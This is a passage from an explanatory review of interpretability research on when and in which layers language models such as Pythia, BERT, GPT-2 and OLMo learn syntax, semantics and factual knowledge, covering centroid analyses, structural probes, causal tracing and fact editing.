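Unlike BERT and XLM-R, GPT-style models predict each word using only the words before it. Much of the evidence about how they develop comes from Pythia, a series of models of different sizes whose developers released checkpoints from the start of training. Most Pythia results indicate that models learn syntax before semantics. The evidence that their layers encode the two in the same order is weaker, because syntax can be read from nearly every layer of GPT-style models. The one study that followed syntax and semantics across both layers and checkpoints found signs that the layers encoding syntax changed during training.

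### Separating structure from meaning by averaging

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared whole sentences that share only their structure or only their meaning, instead of training probes on labels such as "subject".

One of their sentences is "We must carefully observe the rules". "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items" have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. Averaging the vectors of many such sentences should cancel out the different meanings and leave what the sentences share. This average is the *syntactic centroid*. For the *semantic centroid*, they average the vectors of the first sentence's translations into six languages, including Spanish, Turkish and Chinese.

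To remove the syntactic part of a sentence vector $X$, they subtract its projection onto the syntactic centroid $S$:

$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

Suppose the sentence vector $X$ is (3, 4) and the centroid $S$ is (2, 0). Then $X \cdot S$ is 6 and $|S|^2$ is 4, so the projection is 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0), and subtracting it from $X$ leaves (0, 4). The syntactic share is the projection's squared length divided by that of the whole vector, which is 9/25, or 36%. The semantic share is calculated in the same way.

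"Syntax" here means the order of parts of speech, which doesn't always determine a sentence's structure. For example, "He opened the box with a knife" and "He read the book about the war" have the same parts of speech in the same order, but "with a knife" describes the opening, while "about the war" describes the book. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples of their sentences and found that each sequence mostly had one structure. Even so, their measure is closer to part-of-speech tagging than to parsing.

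### Depth in DeepSeek-V3

To measure how strongly each layer encodes structure, Acevedo and colleagues gave each of about 2,000 sentences a *twin* with the same sequence of parts of speech. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour among the other sentences and checked whether the twins of those two sentences were also close. The score is 0 if the positions of the sentences and those of their twins are unrelated, and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. A score of 0.7 means that the neighbour's twin is, on average, about the 300th closest of 2,000 to the original sentence's twin, compared with the 1,000th by chance. To measure meaning, they used English paraphrases instead of twins, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for the sentence about rules.

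In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the syntactic score was above 0.7 in every layer. The semantic score was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. The syntactic result comes from joining the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves their order. When the researchers averaged the vectors instead, the syntactic score fell but stayed above 0.4, while the semantic score rose.

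These results only partly support an ordering by layer, because the order depends on how depth is defined. Syntax is below semantics if a property's depth is the lowest layer at which it is easy to read. If depth is instead an average over layers, the two could tie near the middle, because a flat profile and a central peak have similar averages. The high syntactic score in the earliest layers also suggests that this kind of syntax needs little computation, as the part of speech of most words is clear without context.

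The semantic profile also varies between models. Qwen2-7B gave broadly similar results to DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma3-12B the semantic score peaked much earlier in the network and then fell to its lowest point.

The best argument for expecting the two orders to match is that meaning depends on structure, and the centroids also allow a partial test of this. Removing the syntactic centroid lowered the semantic score, especially in the central layers, while removing the semantic centroid barely changed the syntactic score. We would expect this asymmetry if meaning builds on structure.

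However, another of their tests gives the opposite result. They used each sentence's vector to search for its paraphrase among all the paraphrases, and counted how often the right one was in the top three. Removing the syntactic centroid raised the success rate from 85% to 90%. The removal had clearly worked, because a classifier's accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech fell from 85% to 10%. So the meaning of these sentences, which have at most ten words, can remain readable after most of the information about their structure is gone. The model may still have needed that structure, since a layer could use syntax to compute a meaning and then store the two separately.

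### Time in Pythia-6.9B

Acevedo and colleagues then calculated the syntactic and semantic shares at checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from the untrained model to the end of training at step 143,000. For each checkpoint, they recorded the largest value of each share across all layers. The syntactic share reached about half of the squared length very early in training. The semantic share grew gradually and peaked much later.

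At step 512, 0.4% of the way through training, the syntactic share had risen greatly, but it was distributed across the layers differently than at the end. The researchers leave explaining this difference to future work. The semantic share built up gradually in the middle layers.

These results give some support to rank match, because the model learns syntax before semantics and, in finished models, the syntactic share is larger than the semantic share in the early layers. But this compares only two properties, so a random order would match half the time.

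Syntax did not grow in place, at least on this measure, because its distribution across layers at step 512 differed from its distribution at the end of training. Semantics fits the strong form better, since it grew in the central layers, where the final model encodes it. In BERT, by contrast, the information for nearly all the tasks changed depth after the model had learned much of what the probes could detect.

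The time course is less certain than it looks, because the syntactic share can fall without any loss of syntactic information. If the syntactic part of a vector has length 3 and everything else has length 3, the syntactic share of the squared length is 9/18, or 50%. If the rest grows to length 6, the share drops to 9/45, or 20%, although the syntactic part hasn't changed. The early peak therefore shows when syntax took up its largest share of the vector, and syntax may have remained just as readable afterwards.

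The syntactic centroid may also reflect shared words. In the example sentences, the second-to-last word is always "the", and the Pythia analysis uses only the last three tokens. A sentence and its twin share about 10% of their words on average, so shared words can't be a large part of every comparison. But "the" is one of the first words a model learns to predict, so some of the surge at step 512 could come from the model learning function words before it learned much about sentence structure.

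Semantics may seem to grow late in Pythia because the translations used to measure it are in six languages that the model doesn't officially support. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that enough text in these languages got into the training data for the method to work, because the results at the final checkpoint resemble those of the other models. That reasoning supports the final result better than it supports the timing. Pythia might encode the meaning of the English sentences early and take much longer to connect them with Turkish or Arabic. In the multilingual BLOOM models, neurons came to represent the same concepts across languages only gradually. Repeating the analysis with English paraphrases would help to show whether Pythia learns meaning late or is only late to connect it across languages.

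Any overlap between the syntactic and semantic centroids also counts as syntax in the Pythia analysis, because the researchers removed the syntactic direction from the semantic centroid. The overlap is small in the fully trained DeepSeek-V3, with an average cosine similarity of 0.1. It could be larger early in training, when a model has had less time to separate the two centroids.

### Why the first 2,000 steps matter

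A series of checkpoints that began a few thousand steps later would not show the surge at step 512. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested Pythia-1B on the subject-verb agreement pairs in BLiMP and found that grammatical behaviour also changes quickly in this period. Their last checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens, corresponds to step 143,000, so each step covers 2 million tokens. This conversion puts their results on the same timeline as those for Pythia-6.9B.

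| Step | Tokens | Share of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 million | 0.04% | Pythia-1B is near chance on agreement |
| 512 | 1 billion | 0.4% | The syntactic share surges in Pythia-6.9B, and Pythia-1B begins to improve on agreement |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 1.4% | Pythia-1B gets over 90% of the agreement pairs right |
| 143,000 | 286 billion | 100% | Its accuracy on agreement has stayed about the same |

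The results at 1 billion tokens suggest that Pythia-1B learned agreement with irregular plurals, such as "women", before agreement across a distracting clause. It had learned both by step 2,000. Several of the earlier studies also found that local syntax comes before long-range syntax.

A series whose first checkpoint is at step 5,000 would miss that order. It could also mislead about depth, because the evidence against growth in place is the syntactic profile at step 512. Without that checkpoint, syntax might seem to have been in its final layers from the beginning. Using only late checkpoints therefore makes the strong form of the match look better supported, because it leaves out the period in which that form would fail.

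OLMo-1B needed about eight times as many tokens as Pythia-1B to reach stable accuracy on agreement, but a similar share of its training run. Bayazit and colleagues saw its accuracy improve at 2 billion and 4 billion tokens and consolidate further at around 33 billion, after which it mostly levelled off. OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens in total, so 33 billion is only 1.1% of its run, close to the 1.4% that Pythia-1B needed.

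### The same probe for sentence structure and noun meaning

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) tested both syntax and semantics with a *structural probe*, whereas such comparisons often use a different kind of test for each. They used the probe to look for a part of the vector space where distances between words match distances in a linguistic diagram.

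For syntax, the diagram is the sentence's dependency tree. In "The quick brown fox jumps", "brown" is one link from "fox" and two links from "jumps", so the probe should place it closer to "fox". For meaning, the diagram is WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, with "animal" above "cat". The distance between two nouns is the number of links between them. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distances as close as possible to these numbers:

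$$\hat{B} = \arg\min_{B} \sum_{(i,j)} \Big|\, \lVert (h_i - h_j)B \rVert_2^2 - d_{ij} \Big|$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the model's vectors for two words, and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them. The score is the correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones on new examples. The researchers used only nouns to test for meaning because, if they had included other parts of speech, a probe could have scored well by separating nouns from verbs.

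The best layer of Pythia-1.4B scored 0.81 on syntax but only 0.29 on noun meaning. Syntax scores soon stopped improving as the models got larger, while noun-meaning scores rose from 0.12 in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.29 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.42 in Llama-2-7B. Larger models seem to improve much more at arranging tens of thousands of nouns by meaning than at identifying which words in a sentence are linked.

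During Pythia's training, the syntax score levelled off while the structure of noun meanings emerged progressively. This is consistent with Pythia learning syntax first, but Orhan and colleagues didn't directly compare the timing of the two in Pythia. Their formal comparison was in a speech model, which learned to distinguish speech sounds first, then partly learned noun meaning, and learned syntax last. Each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before.

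The position of noun meaning in that sequence is doubtful. The speech model scored only 0.10 on it, and models of the same size trained on music or environmental sounds scored about 0.07. Much of the score could come from how words sound. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet, and a model can detect the shared word without encoding what "dog" means. The researchers say the order of syntax and noun meaning remains unresolved.

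The syntax score has a similar weakness. Models trained on music or environmental sounds did fairly well on it because neighbouring words are often linked in the syntax tree. In the English speech models, the vectors matched the real trees better than a simple pattern of links between neighbouring words. An early rise in a syntax score could still come partly from encoding which words are neighbours.

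The layer profiles show little sign of an order either. Noun meaning was weakest near the bottom and top of each model and strongest in between. In Llama-2-13B, 34 of the 40 layers reached at least 80% of the best score on both properties. With so much overlap, the difference between the two peaks would be weak evidence of where the model needs each property.

Syntax and semantics can share layers without sharing directions within them. The researchers measured the alignment of the syntactic and semantic subspaces in Llama-2-13B on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical) and found values of about 0.04. Chance would give the same result, because the probes use 200 dimensions of a 5,120-dimensional space, and two random subspaces of that size have an average alignment of 200/5,120, or 0.039. The subspaces are therefore unrelated, but training hasn't pushed them further apart than random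 ones would be.

Orhan and colleagues and Acevedo and colleagues also mean different things by semantics. WordNet distances apply to single nouns outside a sentence, while paraphrases and translations test the meaning of a whole sentence. A model might arrange nouns by meaning in low layers and combine them into a sentence meaning in higher ones, so the two sets of results can't simply be pooled into one depth for semantics.

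### The form and meaning of "let alone"

Behavioural tests give the clearest evidence about the order in which GPT-style models acquire syntax and semantics, though they don't show which layers encode each. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tested both the form and the meaning of "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", so its results for syntax and semantics come from the same words.

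To test meaning, the study gives a model the sentence "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". The model should then assign a higher probability to the statement that lifting a tiny rock is "easier" than lifting a huge one than to the same statement with "harder". But a model could prefer "easier" from general knowledge about rocks, so the study replaces "let alone" with "or" and measures the preference again. If, to use an invented number, the model prefers "easier" by 2 bits with "or", it gets the item right only if it prefers "easier" by more than 2 bits with "let alone".

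The researchers also reversed the adjectives, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". This falsely implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift than huge ones, and a model that understands "let alone" should shift towards that false statement. To test form, they used sentences such as "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which sounds wrong because "let alone" normally needs a negative. The same sentence with "and" is fine.

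Pythia-12B learned the form of "let alone" before its meaning. Its scores on BLiMP and on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things that nouns name, levelled off well before its accuracy on the meaning of "let alone" rose above chance. COMPS tests a kind of semantics, so the late learning of this meaning doesn't show that every kind of meaning comes late.

By the end of training, Pythia-12B got 96.5% of the ordinary meaning items right. Smaller models often failed. Pythia-410M scored 52.0%, barely above chance, and Pythia-1.4B scored 56.9%, lower than the smaller Pythia-1B at 71.3%. Among older models, the smallest GPT-2 scored 99.3% on form but only 61.7% on meaning. The order of acquisition can't be measured in a model that never learns the meaning, but these failures still support a distinction between form and meaning, because they show that a model can learn form without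 meaning.

Frequency may explain some differences between the four expressions. Pythia-12B improved more steadily on the meaning of "let alone" than on the meanings of the other three, and its performance peaked earlier. "Let alone" appears about 2,900 times per billion tokens of its training text, compared with about 800 for "never mind". The real gap is probably larger, because only 31% of the instances of "never mind" in a sample from another corpus were the construction that the study tests. The study doesn't claim that frequency caused the difference.

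The researchers also compared improvements between neighbouring checkpoints. Gains in understanding the meaning of the four expressions correlated moderately (0.48) with gains in knowledge of physical relations, but hardly at all with gains in knowledge of the expressions' form. Learning the form could still be a prerequisite for learning the meaning, because a model that has already learned the form can't keep improving its form score while its grasp of the meaning improves.

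Two Ettin models allow a comparison between masked pretraining (400 million parameters) and next-token pretraining (1 billion). Both learned in broadly the same way as Pythia, although their curves were much noisier. Early in training, both had spikes in accuracy on ordinary items without matching spikes on the reversed ones. At first, they seem to have used "let alone" only where it supported world knowledge they had already learned. Part of what looks like early learning of the construction's meaning could therefore be world knowledge.

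The Ettin checkpoints are 8 to 9 billion tokens apart. Pythia-1B learned agreement in 4 billion tokens, so a similarly fast change in an Ettin model would be over by the first trained checkpoint. The Ettin checkpoints are therefore better suited to studying when models learn semantics than the first stages of learning syntax.

Differences between the tests also make the size of the gap between form and meaning hard to interpret, though its direction is clear. The tests of form concern negation and the movement of phrases, while the tests of meaning require comparing points on a scale. The paper acknowledges that these differences could affect the result.

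### What changes after the score levels off

A model's accuracy can stay the same while the way it reaches its answers changes. To look for such changes, Bayazit and colleagues trained *crosscoders* on the vectors from the middle layer of Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Each crosscoder describes a vector as a combination of a few *features* from a list of 16,384. Several checkpoints share one list, so the researchers can follow the same feature through training.

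They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the correct verb. This can be measured directly by setting the feature to zero and seeing how far the model's preference for the correct verb falls, but they used a faster approximation based on gradients. To get a feature's share at each of three checkpoints, they divided its effect at that checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all three. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

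These are some of the features they found in Pythia-1B:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

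The model relied more on particular words and word endings early in training, and more on grammatical classes later. A feature for prepositions could help with a subject such as "the keys to the cabinet", where the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet".

The shift was visible by 4 billion tokens, and that checkpoint shared most of its important features with the final one. New grammatical features kept emerging and strengthening afterwards, even though accuracy on agreement had already levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period, with more abstract features still emerging up to 3 trillion tokens. BERT's codelengths also kept falling after its probing scores had stopped improving.

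The shift from words to grammar is probably real but may be less clear-cut than it looks. The researchers named the features by hand and found early features harder to interpret. They also studied only agreement, in the middle layer. When a feature for "-ans" fades there, the model may have stopped using it, or its function may have moved to a lower layer. Crosscoders for several layers could distinguish these cases, and the second would be another example of syntax moving between layers after the model had learned it.

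*Model Internal Sleuthing* also suggests that information about particular words fades. As Pythia-6.9B trained, classifier probes became worse at identifying a word's dictionary form, but not its inflection. A vector for "walked" would thus keep a clear sign of the past tense but a weaker sign of the verb "walk". This complicates the idea that models simply move from syntax to semantics, because the choice of verb matters more to a sentence's meaning than the inflection does. It also complicates rank match, because if a property was most readable halfway through training, the final layers may be a poor guide to where the model learned it.

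## World knowledge: when it is learned and in which layers it sits

Language models learn facts late in training. RoBERTa approached its best scores on most of the LAMA tests long after it had learned most of grammar. If the layers follow the same order, facts should be encoded in higher layers than syntax and most of semantics.

Whether they do depends on what "where" means. Take the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The location of this fact could be:

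- the layer at which a decoder can read "Seattle" from the model's vectors,
- the layer whose weights store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, or
- the layer that moves "Seattle" to the position where the model makes its prediction.

A fact involves two positions in the text, the name and the blank to be filled in, so a model can look something up in one layer and use it many layers later. These two steps are hard to tell apart for a part of speech, because the label belongs to the word itself. In the models that researchers have examined most closely, facts are readable at the blank mainly in the upper layers, which also move them there. Evidence suggests that facts are stored in lower layers than these, but that evidence is more disputed.

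### Reading facts from each layer of BERT

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, measured where facts are readable in the 12-layer BERT. BERT's own decoder, which turns a vector into a prediction over the vocabulary, fits only the last layer, so they trained a separate copy for each layer to predict masked words in Wikipedia text, keeping BERT itself frozen. Each decoder then filled in the blanks in LAMA's factual statements. Its score was the share of blanks for which it ranked the right word first.

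The scores rose steadily from layer to layer and grew almost exponentially after layer 8, but the pattern varied by relation. BERT's answers about official languages became identifiable only in the last two layers. Scores for about 15% of the relations in T-REx nearly doubled at the last layer, but the score for the "member of" relation fell in the last layers.

Individual facts can also become harder to recover in later layers. For "Rocky Balboa was born in", the decoder at layer 10 correctly predicted "Philadelphia", but the decoder at the last layer ranked it 26th. Wallat and colleagues estimate that BERT's last layer misses about 18% of the T-REx facts that at least one layer gets right, and about a third of those in the other three LAMA tests. Some of this loss may come from the counting method, because a fact counts as known if any of the twelve decoders predicts it correctly, even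 by chance.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that BERT predominantly stores relational knowledge in its last few layers, but their experiment doesn't show this, because the decoders read only the vector at the masked word. If BERT retrieved Rocky Balboa's birthplace at layer 4 and moved it to the masked word's position at layer 10, the results would look the same. Wallat and colleagues also point out that BERT's last layers learned to predict masked words, so some of the late rise may reflect skill at that task rather than more knowledge.

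### Restoring one vector at a time

To find where a GPT-style model looks a fact up, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed *causal tracing*. It involves running the model three times on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at layer 0, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
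3. In the third run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

If $P_{*}(o)$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}(o)$ its probability after the researchers restore the vector $h$, then

$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}(o) - P_{*}(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean sentence and 0.001 on the noisy one. If restoring a vector raised the noisy probability to 0.5 (an invented figure), its indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability lost to the noise.

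Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. A second group of important vectors was in the last layers, at the final token. Meng and colleagues expected this group because the model makes its prediction there, but the earlier site was a discovery.

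Besides attention, each layer has a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which updates each token's vector separately. At the early site, restoring the MLPs' output had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the late site, attention mattered more. When the researchers held the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped much, while restoring vectors in higher layers still did. So clean vectors in the lowest layers seem to help mainly because MLPs in later layers use them to retrieve the fact.

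Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. In their account, an MLP receives a vector that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and adds remembered properties to it. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the final token. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. If so, a fact could sit at a range of depths, unlike a step in a pipeline, which has to come after the steps it relies on.

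### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps in between. They used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, the same 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Their averages suggest how GPT-2 would process the Space Needle sentence.

First, the model builds up a description of the subject. GPT-style models may split "Space Needle" into the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le", and only the vector at "le" can contain information from the whole name. This last vector gains many properties of the subject as it passes through the layers. For "Iron Man", the words closest to it at layer 40 included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured what share of the 50 closest words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and found that it approached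 50% in the upper-middle layers. Switching off ten consecutive MLPs early in the network cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention.

Next, the final token, "of", receives the relation from "is in the city of", and then information about the subject. Geva and colleagues found this order by preventing the final token from attending to other positions, in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%.

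Finally, attention picks "Seattle" out of the information the model has gathered about the Space Needle. In 68% of the queries, the output of attention in at least one layer had the final answer as its top word. Attention has to select the answer, because in the subject's own vector it ranked only about 1,000th on average, in a vocabulary of some 50,000 words. The fact is partly readable at the name well before it is readable at the blank, but a decoder that counts only the top-ranked word, as in *BERTnesia*, would miss almost all facts at that earlier stage even if it read the right position.

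This account places storage in the early MLPs as well as the middle ones that Meng and colleagues identified. The upper layers also seem to store some facts as well as move them. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2, these heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45.

The broad division between early lookup and late extraction also appears in models that, like BERT, learned to use context on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four models, including two of this kind, LLaDA and Dream. Dream is weaker evidence than LLaDA because its training started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model. Even so, the result makes it plausible that BERT looks up facts well below the layers where Wallat and colleagues could read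 them.

The parts that store facts can differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-based models but found that facts in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention.

### Does causal tracing find where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by editing facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that turns a key (the subject) into a value (its properties). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they calculate a key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then look for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

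$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values that the matrix already holds. The constraint inserts the new fact, and the rest of the formula disturbs the old ones as little as possible. On a standard test, the method changed GPT-2 XL's answer 99.8% of the time. It seems natural to infer that the edited layer is where the model had kept the fact.

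Hase and colleagues showed that this inference fails. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits still worked in layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods normally change. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a strong tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

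Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing and edit success with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets, so the lack of variation is unlikely to be the only reason tracing explained so little.

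The result weakens the argument from editing more than it weakens causal tracing. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 doesn't show that layer 6 held the original fact. The model may output the new answer whichever layer it is added to. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find which vectors carry a fact. But a vector that carries a fact contains everything the layers below have added to it, so the weights that produced the fact could be in any of those layers.

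Tracing also doesn't identify single layers precisely. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Space Needle fact to layer 18 with the wording "is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". It traced three sentences about the Eiffel Tower to layers 12, 16 and 20. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak in Qwen3-8B moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after further training to follow instructions.

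Causal tracing is imprecise partly because many layers contribute to recalling a fact. In LLaDA, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that no single MLP had an effect above about 0.03. The MLPs of layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, and adding the attention of layer 0 raised it to 0.94. LLaDA had a second peak at layers 18 to 25, but the paper interprets it as a channel for facts the model has already retrieved. Causal tracing can therefore locate facts in a region such as the lower third of the network, but not in a single layer such as layer 15.

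### The stages of learning a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) explain why models learn facts late by the order in which the parts of the recall mechanism develop. The depth at which facts are stored doesn't explain the delay. The researchers trained an 8-layer GPT-style model on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording varied so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

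The model learned in three stages. In the first, which was very short, it learned how common each answer was. With 256 equally common birthplaces, for example, it would learn to give each a probability of 1/256, which is a loss of 8 bits per answer. In the second stage, the loss stayed at this level for a long time. The model learned which person went with which birthplace only in the third stage. The length of the second-stage plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, and the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

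RoBERTa's early plateau on T-REx, where common answers are often right, may reflect the same first stage.

The model kept changing during the plateau while its score stayed flat. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from different checkpoints of an earlier run. Patterns from later in the plateau led to faster learning, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. During the plateau, the model also began to attend more to the person's name when predicting an attribute. They argue that until then, an error in the predicted birthplace sends little useful correction back to the name, where the model needs to store the fact.

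According to the earlier research they build on, the first attention layer joins the parts of a name, the MLPs look up the facts, and the last attention layer extracts the answer. Their model learned to join names within a few hundred steps, developed extraction during the plateau, and learned the individual facts last. If the parts are where that research places them, the layers learned in the order bottom, top, middle. The layers that store facts could not learn them until the layer above could extract them, which is the reverse of the argument from dependence, in which higher layers cannot learn until lower ones have.

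The evidence comes from a small model and artificial text, and Zucchet and colleagues suspect that names came together so early partly because of how they built the biographies. But *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support from another setting. It describes research on models trained further on new facts, in which recall mechanisms developed in the deeper layers first and then in the shallower ones.

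### When does a model know a fact?

The training step at which a model learns a fact also depends on how researchers ask for it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

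If a model has a single store of facts, then once it can answer "Paris" in one format, it should also do so in any other format it has mastered. Writing $E(f,t)$ for the checkpoint at which fact $f$ emerges in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ for the earliest checkpoint at which it emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ for the one at which the model becomes competent in format $t$, the prediction is

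$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Suppose the model names Paris in answer to an open question at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30. It should then choose Paris from a list of options by checkpoint 30. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the model did not choose the correct answer by the expected checkpoint. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

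Some of these failures may occur because the model still struggles with the format, rather than because it stores facts separately for each format. This is possible because Elhelo and colleagues count a model as competent in a format once it gets a quarter of the facts right. They also have evidence for separate stores from other models. In OLMo-2-7B, they found small sets of MLP neurons and attention heads for each combination of fact and format. For facts about official languages, removing a set reduced accuracy by 29 to 89% in its own format, but by no more than 8% in the others. However, they trained the search to avoid parts that several formats need, so a shared store could exist alongside the separate ones.

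Both results make it risky to assign a fact a single acquisition step or storage site. Facts that OLMo learned in formats where it has to produce the answer generally emerged in the other formats too, but facts it learned by choosing between answers often didn't. LAMA may therefore detect a fact late both because it tests only whether a model can fill in missing words and because its wording is fixed.

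Commonsense knowledge raises the same problem. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested a BERT model at 20 points during 1 million training steps on properties such as a robin's ability to fly. The probability of the right word first peaked at step 50,000, which suggests that BERT learned this knowledge early. That was the earliest point for which they report results, so the true peak may have come sooner. But the gap between the right word and a plausible wrong one kept growing, and by that measure BERT was still learning much later.

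Porada and colleagues also tested whether BERT infers commonsense facts from other facts. At each checkpoint, they gave the model one training update that included a premise like "birds can fly". If BERT reasoned from general rules, the update should have made "robins can fly" more likely. By the end of training, the update raised the probability of the right property no more than that of the wrong one, and it raised the probability that robins are "fish" more than the probability that they are "birds". They conclude that BERT learns commonsense from which words occur together. They tested only one kind of inference, but the result gives little reason to expect this knowledge to need higher layers than grammar does.

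A model can also use facts it has just read, which is a different ability from recalling stored ones. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear" and then asked what Bob eats. In the fully trained models, the vector after the question mainly reflected the order of the facts, so when the question was about Bob, it represented "the second fact" rather than Bob.

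In OLMo-2-7B, this way of finding a fact developed early. After 5 billion tokens of training, the model still represented the question by the person's name. By 42 billion it had switched to order of mention, although it answered only half the questions correctly. The arrangement across layers took far longer to develop. In the finished model, some layers point to a fact in a way that works for any list, and higher layers hold the answer. Zhou first found all the stages together at 839 billion tokens, and they formed one unbroken sequence only in the final model. BERT also learned much of the content of its tasks long before those tasks separated into layers. In both cases, the model learned to do something before the layers that do it were fixed, though Zhou's result does not show how deep in the model facts are stored.

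### Do facts break the rank match?

| Meaning of "where" | Main evidence | Do late facts sit high? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable at the blank | BERT: steepest growth after layer 8 of 12 | Yes |
| Stored in the weights | GPT-2 XL: strongest tracing effect at layer 15 of 48, with some links in upper attention heads | Mostly no |
| Moved to the output | GPT-2: attention in the middle and upper layers | Yes |

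A rough calculation shows how much the agreement between learning order and layer order depends on where facts sit. For parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference in BERT, three pairs have the same order in time and depth, one has the opposite order, and two are tied. Suppose BERT learns facts after all four. If facts also sit above all four, they add four matching pairs, and Kendall's tau is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. If they sit a third of the way up, above parts of speech but below the rest, they add one matching pair and three opposite ones, and tau is (4 − 4)/10 = 0.

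These figures combine acquisition times from BERT and RoBERTa with storage depths from GPT-2, so they only illustrate the size of the effect. The comparison is fairest when facts and grammar are measured in the same way. Linguistic probes test where a property is readable, and by that measure facts fit the match between learning order and layer order in BERT. But a part-of-speech probe reads the word it labels, while Wallat and colleagues' decoders read a blank some distance from the name. Facts therefore appear deeper partly because the model uses layers to move them from the name to the blank.

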